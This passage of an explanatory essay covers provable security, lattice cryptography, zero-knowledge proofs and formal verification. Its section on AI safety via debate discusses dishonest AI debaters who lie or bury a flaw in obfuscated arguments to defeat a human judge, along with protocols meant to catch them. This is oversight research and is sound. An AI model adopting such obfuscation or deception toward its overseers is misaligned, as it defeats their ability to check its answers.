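OAEP did prove secure when used with RSA. Shoup found a proof for RSA with exponent 3, and Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues proved it for all exponents in *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2004, first presented in 2001), using the fact that in RSA, recovering s alone is as hard as recovering s and t together. In Shoup's words, RSA with OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The standard did not change. The programmers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added a comment to their code that refers readers to Shoup's paper for problems with the original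 proof, as ETSI's copy of the code shows.

So a scheme with an invalid proof became a standard, and no attack ever exploited the flaw. In 2001 James Manger published a different kind of attack on OAEP. He showed that some implementations revealed, through error messages or response times, the step at which decryption had failed, and that an attacker could use this information to decrypt messages. The security game does not model such leaks.

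### What the proofs are worth

The OAEP episode contributed to a long dispute over "provable security". The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began publishing critiques of it in 2004. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), their survey of these critiques, lists ten important security proofs that turned out to contain errors, seven of which had appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. It also describes many failures with other causes.

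In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a key is secure. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke all existing implementations. Each device sends a point with two coordinates, and the check that protects against tampering covered only the first. An attacker who replaced the second coordinate with zero could learn the key a quarter of the time. Lindell's proof treated the points as abstract objects without coordinates, so it assumed the check covered the whole point.

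In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich replied to an early critique by Koblitz and Menezes and called its claims "utterly wrong". An attacker acts after the design is finished and looks for situations the designer didn't foresee, so the designer's intuition about normal situations is of little use. Goldreich concluded that the only justifiable assumption about attackers concerns their computing power. Designers also have to assume that some problem is hard to solve, and he argued that a simple assumption is easier to judge than a complicated one. For example, most people find it plausible that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If such functions exist, then hard problems can have zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone of a claim without revealing anything else, even though intuition suggests that such proofs can't exist.

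The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs make designers precise and rule out whole categories of attack, but they object that the word "proof" reassures people who won't read the assumptions. Goldreich was mainly defending a method of research, and he wrote that applying theory in practice takes judgment. The theorist Richard Lipton, in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), thought that Koblitz had made serious points. Lipton recalled that when a colleague's formula for the security of an operating system turned out to be true of every function, the colleague wasn't bothered and said they would have to find another formula.

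Koblitz and Menezes argue convincingly that a published proof is weak evidence until other people have checked the proof and whether it matches the product. They don't show that designers would do better without proofs. A list of failures, like a list of successes, is weak evidence without the total number of cases, and unproved systems such as the old PKCS #1 format have also failed.

### Loose reductions

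Even a correct proof may guarantee very little. Cryptographers measure security in bits. A problem has 128-bit hardness if the best method for solving it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose that a system's security reduces to such a problem, but the solver needs 2⁶⁰ times as many steps as the attacker it runs. An attacker who takes T steps then yields a solver that takes 2⁶⁰ × T steps. Since this can't be less than 2¹²⁸, T must be at least

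2¹²⁸ / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁸

The proof therefore guarantees only 68 bits of security. A million processors that each perform a billion steps a second would take about ten quadrillion years to perform 2¹²⁸ steps, but about three and a half days to perform 2⁶⁸.

Losses of this size occur in practice. Bernstein (2024) notes that the best theorems for one common way of strengthening public-key encryption lose a factor of about 2q, where q is the number of times the attacker evaluates a hash function. A determined attacker could make q very large, and 2⁵⁹ evaluations would produce a loss as large as the one in the example.

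A system with a loose proof may still have 128 bits of security, even though the proof is too weak to show it. The designer could guarantee 128 bits by choosing a problem of 188-bit hardness, but this would require larger keys and slow down encryption. According to Koblitz and Menezes, standards bodies generally set key sizes as if the reduction had no loss. That usually works, but the signature scheme MQDSS was one exception. It had a reduction and a claimed strength of 128 bits, but in 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found a way to forge its signatures in about 2⁹⁵ steps. This didn't contradict the proof, which gave no guarantee for any particular key size.

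### A machine not yet built

In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. To factor a number N, his algorithm finds the period with which the powers of a smaller number repeat modulo N. Modulo 15, the powers of 7 are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a large N the period can be very long, and ordinary computers have no known fast way to find it. A quantum computer can process many powers at once so that the wrong periods cancel out. The same approach breaks Diffie and Hellman's method.

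No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this to real keys. But attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a large enough one exists, so data that must stay secret for decades is already at risk. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466* reports that Cloudflare recently moved its deadline for full protection to 2029 because of advances in quantum computing, and that a United States executive order sets a deadline of 2030.

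The main replacement for the threatened methods is based on lattices. A lattice is the set of points reachable from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of given vectors. Finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is easy in two dimensions but seems infeasible in several hundred, even for a quantum computer.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be a poor basis for encryption, because keys are random and a random instance may be easy. Ralph Merkle and Hellman built a cryptosystem in 1978 on an NP-complete problem, one of a large family for which nobody knows a fast general method. Shamir was able to break it in 1982 because the instances it used were much easier than the worst ones.

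In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved a theorem that closes this gap for some lattice problems. With later improvements, the theorem shows that secure hash functions exist if no polynomial-time method can approximate the shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n (*Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time*, 2022). By the reduction, anyone who could break the hash function for random keys could solve the approximation problem for every lattice, including the hardest.

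### Learning with errors

In 2005 Oded Regev extended the idea to public-key encryption with a problem called learning with errors. Suppose x and y are secret numbers, and someone publishes three equations modulo 17 in which each right-hand side may be off by 1:

2x + 7y ≈ 8

5x + y ≈ 2

11x + 4y ≈ 2

The secret is x = 3 and y = 5, which gives 7, 3 and 2. Anyone could find it with school algebra if the equations had no errors. Because they do, solving the first two exactly gives x = 11 and y = 15, which is far from the secret and gives 11 instead of 2 in the third equation. The small errors grow as the algebra combines the equations. With two unknowns it is easy to try all 289 possible pairs, but ML-KEM-768, a version of the method that web browsers use, has 768 unknowns modulo 3329.

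The noisy equations can serve as a public key. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them. For example, the first and third add up to 13x + 11y ≈ 10. The sender transmits this sum unchanged to send a 0. To send a 1, the sender first adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side, which becomes 18, or 1 modulo 17. The receiver knows that x = 3 and y = 5, and computes 13 × 3 + 11 × 5 = 94, which is 9 modulo 17. Subtracting 9 from the transmitted right-hand side, modulo 17, leaves 1 if the bit was 0 and 9 if it was 1. The receiver decodes the bit as 0 if the result is nearer to 0 and as 1 if it is nearer to 8.

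The security proof, like Goldwasser and Micali's, uses a fake key, in this case one whose right-hand sides are random numbers. With enough equations, a ciphertext made with the fake key hides the bit completely, so an attacker who wins the game with the real key can distinguish noisy equations from random numbers. Regev proved that anyone who can do this efficiently can also find short vectors in the hardest lattices with a quantum computer.

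The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for quantum-resistant methods in 2016. In August 2024, 19 years after Regev's paper, it published ML-KEM as the standard FIPS 203. ML-KEM uses a more structured and efficient form of learning with errors. Much of that lag was again a wait for demand, since NIST's call came 11 years after the paper.

Adoption was then quick. Cloudflare had switched on an early version by default in 2022, and coverage grew as browser updates added support, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks* reports that 29 percent of Cloudflare's traffic had this protection at the start of 2025 and 52 percent by early December. TechnologyChecker, which includes automated traffic, puts the share at 32 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 57 percent in the same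 quarter of 2026. These figures cover only key agreement between the browser and Cloudflare, not digital signatures or the rest of the path to a website's own server.

### Whether proofs or attacks set the key sizes

Designers of lattice systems choose key sizes by estimating how long the best known attacks would take, without using the worst-case proofs. In *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, Gärtner (2023) calculated the dimension, roughly the number of unknowns, that a system would need if its security relied on those proofs. Systems that aim for 256 bits of security typically use a dimension of about 1,000. To guarantee just 128 bits through Regev's reduction, Gärtner needed a dimension of about 35,800, or 9,400 even when he ignored the reduction's running time.

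Koblitz and Menezes report that, for one reasonable choice of key size, Regev's reduction loses a factor of 2⁵⁰⁴, so the proof guarantees nothing at that size.

The theorems may still be useful as a check on the design. Daniele Micciancio and Regev wrote that such a reduction assures us that a construction has no fundamental flaws. Gärtner considers this a weak reason to prefer learning with errors to NTRU, a lattice system from 1996 that has no such proof for its usual settings. NTRU also suggests that engineers would have had lattice encryption without Ajtai's and Regev's theorems. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, used a variant of NTRU by default from 2022 until 2025, when it switched to ML-KEM.

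In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by a version of its model Claude. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems, including some versions of the problem behind ML-KEM, in quasi-polynomial time. A quasi-polynomial running time, such as n to the power log n, grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed.

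At the sizes in use, the attack is far slower than older ones. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. This makes it a galactic algorithm, one that is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice. CIRG expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will extend to practical sizes.

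The discovery weakens the theoretical case for structured lattices, because the assurance a reduction gives depends on how hard the problem it starts from is. It has not so far changed the estimates that set ML-KEM's key sizes. The case for lattices without the extra structure is now stronger, since Anthropic found no better attack on them and some of its other results support their security. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, with the largest keys that each application can support, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* describes how browsers already combine ML-KEM-768 with an older method from the Diffie–Hellman family, so that an attacker would have to break both.

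### Ciphers and hash functions without reductions

Public-key methods are slow, so a browser uses them only to agree on a key. A faster cipher then encrypts the data, most often the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), designed by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. No reduction connects AES to a famous hard problem. NIST chose it in 2000 from fifteen candidates, after cryptographers had spent two years trying to break them. Daemen and Rijmen used mathematics to show that AES resists two known families of attack, but cryptographers trust it to resist others because in 25 years nobody has found a method much faster than guessing the key.

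The hash function SHA-256 has a similar record, but other hash functions have been broken. Rivest published MD5 in 1992, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced two inputs with the same output, which a secure hash function is supposed to make infeasible. In 2017 researchers did the same for SHA-1, which dates from 1995. Proofs for larger systems rely on assumptions about components like these. The proof for OAEP assumes that its hash functions are ideal, and proofs for ways of encrypting long messages with AES assume that AES behaves like a random scrambling.

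Cryptographers have tried to build fast components on reductions too, with poor results. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator produces random-looking bits, and its security reduces to factoring. To make it faster, some researchers recommended taking 9 bits from each step with a 768-bit key, based on a theorem about how security grows with key size. When Koblitz and Menezes put those numbers into the best exact bounds available, one bound covered only attackers with a hugely negative running time, so it guaranteed nothing.

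For a long time, a cryptographic system could become a standard without a security proof. Koblitz and Menezes write of the American signature standard DSA, from the early 1990s, that "inefficiency was a deal-breaker, but absence of a reductionist security proof was not". Having a reduction also doesn't determine whether a system would remain secure against a quantum computer. The best general quantum attack on a cipher like AES takes about the square root of the number of steps needed to try every key, which leaves a 256-bit key with 128 bits of security. A quantum computer would completely break RSA with OAEP, even though its repaired proof is still valid.

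## Interactive and zero-knowledge proofs

An interactive proof lets a weak computer, the verifier, check a claim made by a much more powerful one, the prover, which may be dishonest. The theory dates from 1985, but for almost thirty years most of its protocols were far too slow to run. The first paying users were in cryptocurrency. Some alignment researchers now hope that similar methods will let people check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

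### Questions the prover can't predict

A conventional proof is a text that anyone can read. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, wanted to include proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listener may interrupt with questions. In their model the verifier has only polynomial time but can toss coins, and the prover has unlimited computing power. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

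- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with very high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with very low probability.

Their first example uses the squares modulo n, on which Goldwasser and Micali had built their encryption scheme. Suppose a prover claims that 5 is not a square modulo 21. The verifier picks a random r and secretly tosses a coin, then sends r² mod 21 for heads or 5r² mod 21 for tails. With r = 2, that is 4 or 20. The prover has to say how the coin landed. If the claim is true, this is easy for a powerful prover, because r² is a square and 5r² is not. If 5 were a square, both would be random squares and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

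### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a protocol that most later systems build on in some form. It checks the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs of 0 and 1. For example, if g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 17, the four values are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the sum is 9. The prover can convince the verifier of this as follows.

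1. The prover adds up g over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 5x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number, 4, and computes 5 × 4 + 2 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. The prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 5.
3. The prover sends g(4, y), which is 4y + 9. Its values at 0 and 1 are 9 and 13, and they add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17, as required.
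4. The verifier picks another random number, 6, and computes 4 × 6 + 9 = 33, which is 16 modulo 17. It then computes g(4, 6) directly, also gets 16, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. The true line 5x + 2 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 6x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. Two different lines agree in at most one place, here x = 0. When the verifier picks 4, the false line gives 9 instead of 5, so the prover has to defend a second false sum. It could send 8y + 9, which passes the next check. The verifier then picks 6, where this line gives 6, but finds that g(4, 6) is 16 and rejects the claim.

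The liar escapes only if one of the verifier's two random numbers falls where a false line meets the true one. The chance of that is at most 1/17 + 1/17 = 2/17, so the verifier catches the lie at least 88 percent of the time. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general upper bound on the chance of escape, which is the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable divided by the size of the number system. Practical systems draw their random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁸ or more, which makes the chance negligible.

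The verifier saves no work when the sum has only two variables. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier checks only 30 short messages and evaluates g at one point.

Logical formulas can be written as polynomials of this kind, with "x and y" becoming xy and "not x" becoming 1 − x. The sum then counts the assignments that make a formula true, a number that nobody knows how to compute quickly. Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. This means that a polynomial-time verifier, by questioning an all-powerful prover, can check exactly those claims that a computer could decide with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time. These include claims about who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

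The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem followed in 1992. It shows that any proof a computer can check in polynomial time can be rewritten so that a verifier has a good chance of detecting a false claim by reading only a few randomly chosen bits, as few as three in a later version. Repeating the test makes an error as unlikely as the verifier wishes.

### Proving without revealing

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked what the verifier learns beyond the truth of the claim. A prover could show that 5 is not a square modulo 21 by revealing that 21 is 3 × 7, but the verifier would then also learn the factors. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced the conversation without the prover, or at least a conversation that no efficient program can tell apart from it. Goldwasser and colleagues compared the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police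 officer about a crime. The call is pointless if the reporter could have typed out the same conversation at home.

An honest verifier in the protocol for squares learns nothing, because it already knows the results of its coin flips. A dishonest verifier could send any number it chose and learn from the reply whether that number is a square. The 1985 paper therefore gave a longer protocol, in which the verifier must first show that it prepared its number correctly.

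In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every claim with an efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. Their method converts the claim into a claim that the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that linked points always differ. The prover swaps the colors around at random and sends each point's color in encrypted form. The verifier picks a link at random, and the prover reveals the colors at its two ends. Because the prover swaps the colors again before each round, the verifier sees only two different random colors. If no valid coloring exists, at least one link will fail this check. In a network with 100 links, a verifier who ran 1,000 rounds would miss that link less than once in 20,000 attempts.

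### From toys to cryptocurrency

One motive for this work was practical. In 1991 László Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy imagined a single reliable PC monitoring a herd of unreliable supercomputers. But Walfish and Blumberg estimated in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (2015) that proofs built directly from the PCP theorem would have taken thousands of years to generate and check, and that storing them would have required more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

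In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that the prover can send a short fingerprint of the long proof, computed with a hash function, instead of the proof itself. The prover then reveals only the positions that the verifier names, along with hash values that tie them to the fingerprint. For a proof with 2⁴⁰ pieces and 32-byte hashes, that takes 40 hash values, or 1,280 bytes, per position. Silvio Micali then removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact, in work he first presented in 1994. A hash of the fingerprint determines the positions, so the prover can finish alone and anyone can check the result later. The guarantee became conditional, because a prover who can break the hash function can cheat. The prover also still had to compute the whole proof.

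Between 2007 and 2013, theorists found much more efficient ways to encode computations, and several groups then built working systems. *Pinocchio*, by Parno, Howell and colleagues, describes a system whose proofs are 288 bytes long whatever the computation and take about 10 milliseconds to check. Walfish and Blumberg found that generating a proof typically took several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. In their test, a computer multiplied two 128 × 128 matrices in 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary rounding, or 103 with exact arithmetic. Checking a Pinocchio proof therefore saved time only compared with exact arithmetic, and only after thousands of multiplications had made up for the setup time. Some systems were a trillion times faster than a naive implementation of the theory, but Walfish and Blumberg still called them "basically toys". They considered cloud computing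 the most promising market and mentioned anonymous Bitcoin payments as a speculative application.

The speculative application, cryptocurrency, came first. Bitcoin's payments are public, so anyone can check that a payer has the money. Zcash, which launched in 2016, lets a payer prove that a payment is valid without revealing the amount or the parties. The project calls itself the first practical application of zk-SNARKs, the modern form of Kilian and Micali's short proofs with zero knowledge added. At first, proving a private payment took an ordinary computer more than half a minute and over three gigabytes of memory. A redesign in 2018 cut this to a few seconds and about 40 megabytes.

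In April 2026 Zcash was worth about $6.3 billion, compared with $1.5 trillion for Bitcoin, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026). Most of its users don't use the proofs. According to cryptonewz's *Inside Zcash* (2025), private addresses hold 20 to 25 percent of the coins and are involved in 30 percent of transactions.

A larger use of these proofs is to avoid repeating computation, which has little to do with secrecy. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, every computer that maintains the ledger normally repeats every transaction. "Layer 2" networks run transactions elsewhere and report the results to the main chain, and *¿Qué son las ZK Proofs* (Maldonado, 2026) describes their move to short proofs that the results are correct. The same method could eventually let computers on the main chain check a proof instead of repeating every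 transaction. In an October 2026 trial on an Ethereum test network, proving a whole block of transactions took six to seven seconds, which is fast enough because a new block appears every 12 seconds. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* reports that the trial used 16 high-end graphics cards and had produced over 36,000 proofs, but that the network's computers still repeat the transactions.

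Identity checks are the newest market for zero-knowledge proofs. Google added the proofs to its Wallet app in 2025 so that people can show they are over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth. Demand comes from legislation. *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026) reports that about half of US states have an age-verification law and that EU countries are moving toward a common app by the end of 2026, but it argues that such checks still put people at risk. The theorem covers only what the proof itself reveals. It doesn't stop a website from recording a visitor's network address or help people who have no accepted ID.

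The tools are also becoming easier to use. Programmers once had to describe a computation as a circuit or a set of equations. According to *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026), Microsoft's Magnetar accepts standard programming languages and is designed to resist quantum attacks. A quantum computer could forge proofs of Pinocchio's type. Neural networks are still hard to handle because they use rounded arithmetic and the protocols require exact numbers. Four decades after the first paper on interactive proofs, Bitan, DeStefano, Goldwasser and colleagues extend the sum-check protocol to claims that are only approximately true, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*.

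### What was missing for thirty years

The first use, Zcash, came 31 years after the 1985 definition, 24 years after Kilian's protocol and three years after Pinocchio. Zcash is a niche product, so the scaling networks and identity apps of the 2020s are a better marker of wide use. By that measure, the lag from the definition is up to 40 years.

For most of that time, proof systems were too inefficient to use, and before about 2013 no general-purpose one was available at any price. There was also no demand. A company that doubts its cloud provider can rerun a sample of the work or hire a second provider, and both cost far less than running a prover that does thousands of times the original work. Blockchains changed this because they have no trusted provider and thousands of computers repeat every step, so one expensive proof may cost less than all the repetition.

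One narrow kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows only that someone knows a secret key, took little computation almost from the start. Claus Schnorr published an efficient version in 1989 and turned it into a signature scheme. The Ed25519 signatures that OpenSSH and many other programs use today descend from it. With an efficient method and an obvious use, this kind of proof reached products much earlier than general zero-knowledge proofs did.

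It is clearer here than for boosting or error-correcting codes that the methods would probably not exist without the theory. Engineers had no practical reason to rewrite programs as polynomials and evaluate them at random points, and nobody seems to have arrived at these methods without the theory. Few people would otherwise have thought that a computation of any length could be checked using a 288-byte proof.

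### AI safety via debate

Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers. This method stops working when people can't tell whether an answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. Each system has an incentive to point out the other's errors, so the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute.

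Suppose two debaters are asked how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). One debater states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half the same way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debates before a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem.

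Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. No theorem proves this, and they consider it an empirical question.

Aaronson raises a more basic objection. OpenAI's alignment team hoped that IP = PSPACE or the PCP theorem would show how a weak verifier could force a powerful AI to tell the truth. But these theorems start from a mathematically precise statement, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as one. Aaronson suggests that finding such a statement may be 90 percent of the problem, though he still hopes for useful results.

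Debate's proponents agree that those two theorems don't carry over. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model human judgment as a black box that programs can consult but not inspect, and note that both theorems are false for computations that consult one. The sum-check example shows the problem, because the verifier had to evaluate g at (4, 6) although the original question involved only zeros and ones. A formula has a value at that point, but a person who answers yes-or-no questions about a contract can't say what the answer would be if "yes" were replaced by 4. Debate never requires such values, so its theorem holds for any black box, including a human judge whose standards nobody has written down.

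In the 2018 version, an honest debater might need exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Under their assumptions, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is, so a person could check a contract of any length by judging a fixed number of its sentences.

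This only partly answers Aaronson's objection. Nobody has to formalize the goal, but people must still be able, in principle, to verify the answer through a long series of small judgments. That may be possible for a claim like "this contract has no loophole", but it is much less clear for a claim about how an AI system will behave in situations it has never encountered.

Debate has a second weakness, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can construct an argument with so many steps that the opponent can't find the wrong one, even if it knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds with a protocol in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and a second estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second system doesn't have to locate the flaw. The protocol's guarantee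 holds only if answers are stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change them. When answers are unstable, the protocol returns none. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that this is safe but makes the protocol useless if it happens often. The protocol also drops counterarguments, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists restoring them as an open problem.

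Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful. A single prover isn't enough in general, because if the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. But a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the answers never changes the result. If a lie requires at least 1 percent of a million human judgments to be wrong, 500 random checks will find a wrong one more than 99 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes anyway and a result that depends on one judgment has little value. This is reasonable for matters of broad opinion, but less so for their own example of a legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions.

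Experiments lag well behind the theory. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Other experiments that year had mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters, which is closer to the case alignment researchers worry about.

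The newest single-prover method has been tested only on a toy problem. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) lets the verifier return the prover to an earlier state and ask it a different question, so that the prover can't adapt its answers to the questions it has already been asked. In tests on 50 selected images of handwritten digits, checking took less work than direct computation for the largest problems, while the prover did about 60 times the original work. The quantity being checked was a majority vote, which the verifier could have estimated by sampling, with no more work and no prover.

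## Formal verification of hardware and software

Formal verification tries to rule out mistakes in a program or chip design by proving that it meets its specification, a written description of what it should do, on every possible input. The short proofs used on blockchains show only that a computer followed a program's instructions, not that the instructions are correct. Researchers worked out the basic methods of formal verification between 1967 and 1981. Chip makers adopted them in the 1990s and some software companies in the 2010s. Most programmers never tried because proofs required so much expert work, much of which AI systems now do.

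### Proving a loop correct

In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove facts about a program by attaching a claim to each arrow of its flowchart and checking that every step leads from a true claim to another true claim. Two years later Tony Hoare turned this into rules for program text. The rules deal with statements called Hoare triples:

{P} S {Q}

This means that if P is true before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example, the following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

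```
s := 0; i := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

We want to prove that if n ≥ 0 at the start, then s = n(n + 1)/2 at the end. A test can confirm this for only one n at a time. A proof for every n needs a loop invariant, a claim that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. A suitable invariant here is

s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n

The proof has three parts.

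- Before the loop, s and i are both 0. The invariant then says that 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ n, and both are true.
- For a pass through the loop, Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. For a claim to be true after x := E, the same claim with E in place of x must be true before. Applying this to the last line gives s + i = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. Applying it to the line above gives s + i + 1 = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n. Subtracting i + 1 from both sides of the equation leaves s = i(i + 1)/2, which the invariant already guarantees. The other condition holds because the loop continues only while i < n.
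- When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, the two are equal, and the invariant becomes s = n(n + 1)/2.

Hoare's rules don't show whether the loop stops. Floyd's method proves that it does by finding a whole number that decreases with every pass and can't fall below zero. Here, that number is n − i.

Once someone has chosen the invariant, a computer can do the rest of this proof. But no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, and people have usually had to supply them. Dafny is a programming language with a largely automatic verifier. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), programmers who use it often still have to write invariants and similar hints, which require logic that most developers have never studied.

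The proof above also assumes that whole numbers have no upper limit. If the computer stores s as an ordinary 32-bit number, the result is wrong from n = 65,536 onward. Hoare knew this and included alternative rules for limited arithmetic, but others overlooked the problem. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search in Java's standard library had failed on very large arrays for about nine years, because the sum of two positions could exceed the largest number available. Bloch had based the code on a version that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known textbook.

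### Model checking

Hoare triples describe programs that compute a result and stop. An operating system is supposed to keep running, and its bugs often depend on the order in which processes happen to act. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed describing such systems with temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson published an algorithm for model checking, which means checking a temporal claim by exploring every state a system can reach.

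Suppose that processes A and B share a printer. Each waits until a variable called lock is 0, sets it to 1, prints, and sets it back to 0. The designer wants it to be always true that A and B are not both printing. There are only 18 conceivable states, because each process can be waiting, about to set the lock, or printing, and the lock has two values. Following every possible step from the start, a model checker soon finds this sequence:

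1. A sees that the lock is 0.
2. B sees that the lock is 0.
3. A sets the lock to 1 and starts printing.
4. B sets the lock to 1 and starts printing.

Testers could run the system for months without hitting this order of events. The usual fix is a processor instruction that reads and sets the lock in one indivisible step. That leaves three reachable states, in which neither process prints, A prints, or B prints, so the claim now holds. But another reasonable claim, that a waiting process always gets to print eventually, is still false, because B could retake the lock every time it becomes free. The model checker would also report that endless cycle.

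The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states. A circuit with 100 on-off memory elements can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. In the late 1980s Kenneth McMillan began using compact diagrams that represent huge sets of states, and by 1990 McMillan, Clarke and colleagues could check some designs with more than 10²⁰ states. Later model checkers also use satisfiability solvers.

Both methods had more than one discoverer. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis published a similar model checking algorithm in 1982. Alan Turing had proved a small program correct by attaching assertions to it in 1949, and Peter Naur described a method like Floyd's in 1966. Both methods would probably have appeared at about the same time without any one of their discoverers, although all of them were researchers.

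### The early case against proofs

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never give programmers the confidence in programs that mathematicians have in theorems. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, but nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a program. The three also argued that the specification of a real system is as long and complicated as the system itself, and that programs change so often that any proof would soon be out of date.

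Machine-checked proofs have largely overcome the objection about readers, because a small, well-studied program verifies every step and nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this also makes AI well suited to writing proofs, since the checker rejects invalid ones and the AI can try again. The objection about specifications is as strong as ever, because people still have to read them and agree on them.

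By the 1990s the critics seemed to be right about practice as well. In the 1970s, many researchers had expected large programs to become dangerously unreliable unless programmers adopted proofs. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare argued that this had not happened because programmers had learned to review designs carefully, test heavily, fix errors in products already in use, and write code that tolerates faults in other code. He saw only a small direct role for proof in large projects, but thought the theory had helped indirectly by giving programmers better concepts and languages.

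Hoare's account is plausible, and it means that counting proved programs understates the effect of his work. Many programmers now write assertions in their code. These are claims of the kind Floyd attached to programs, but they are tested as the program runs instead of being proved.

### Chips, phones and cloud services

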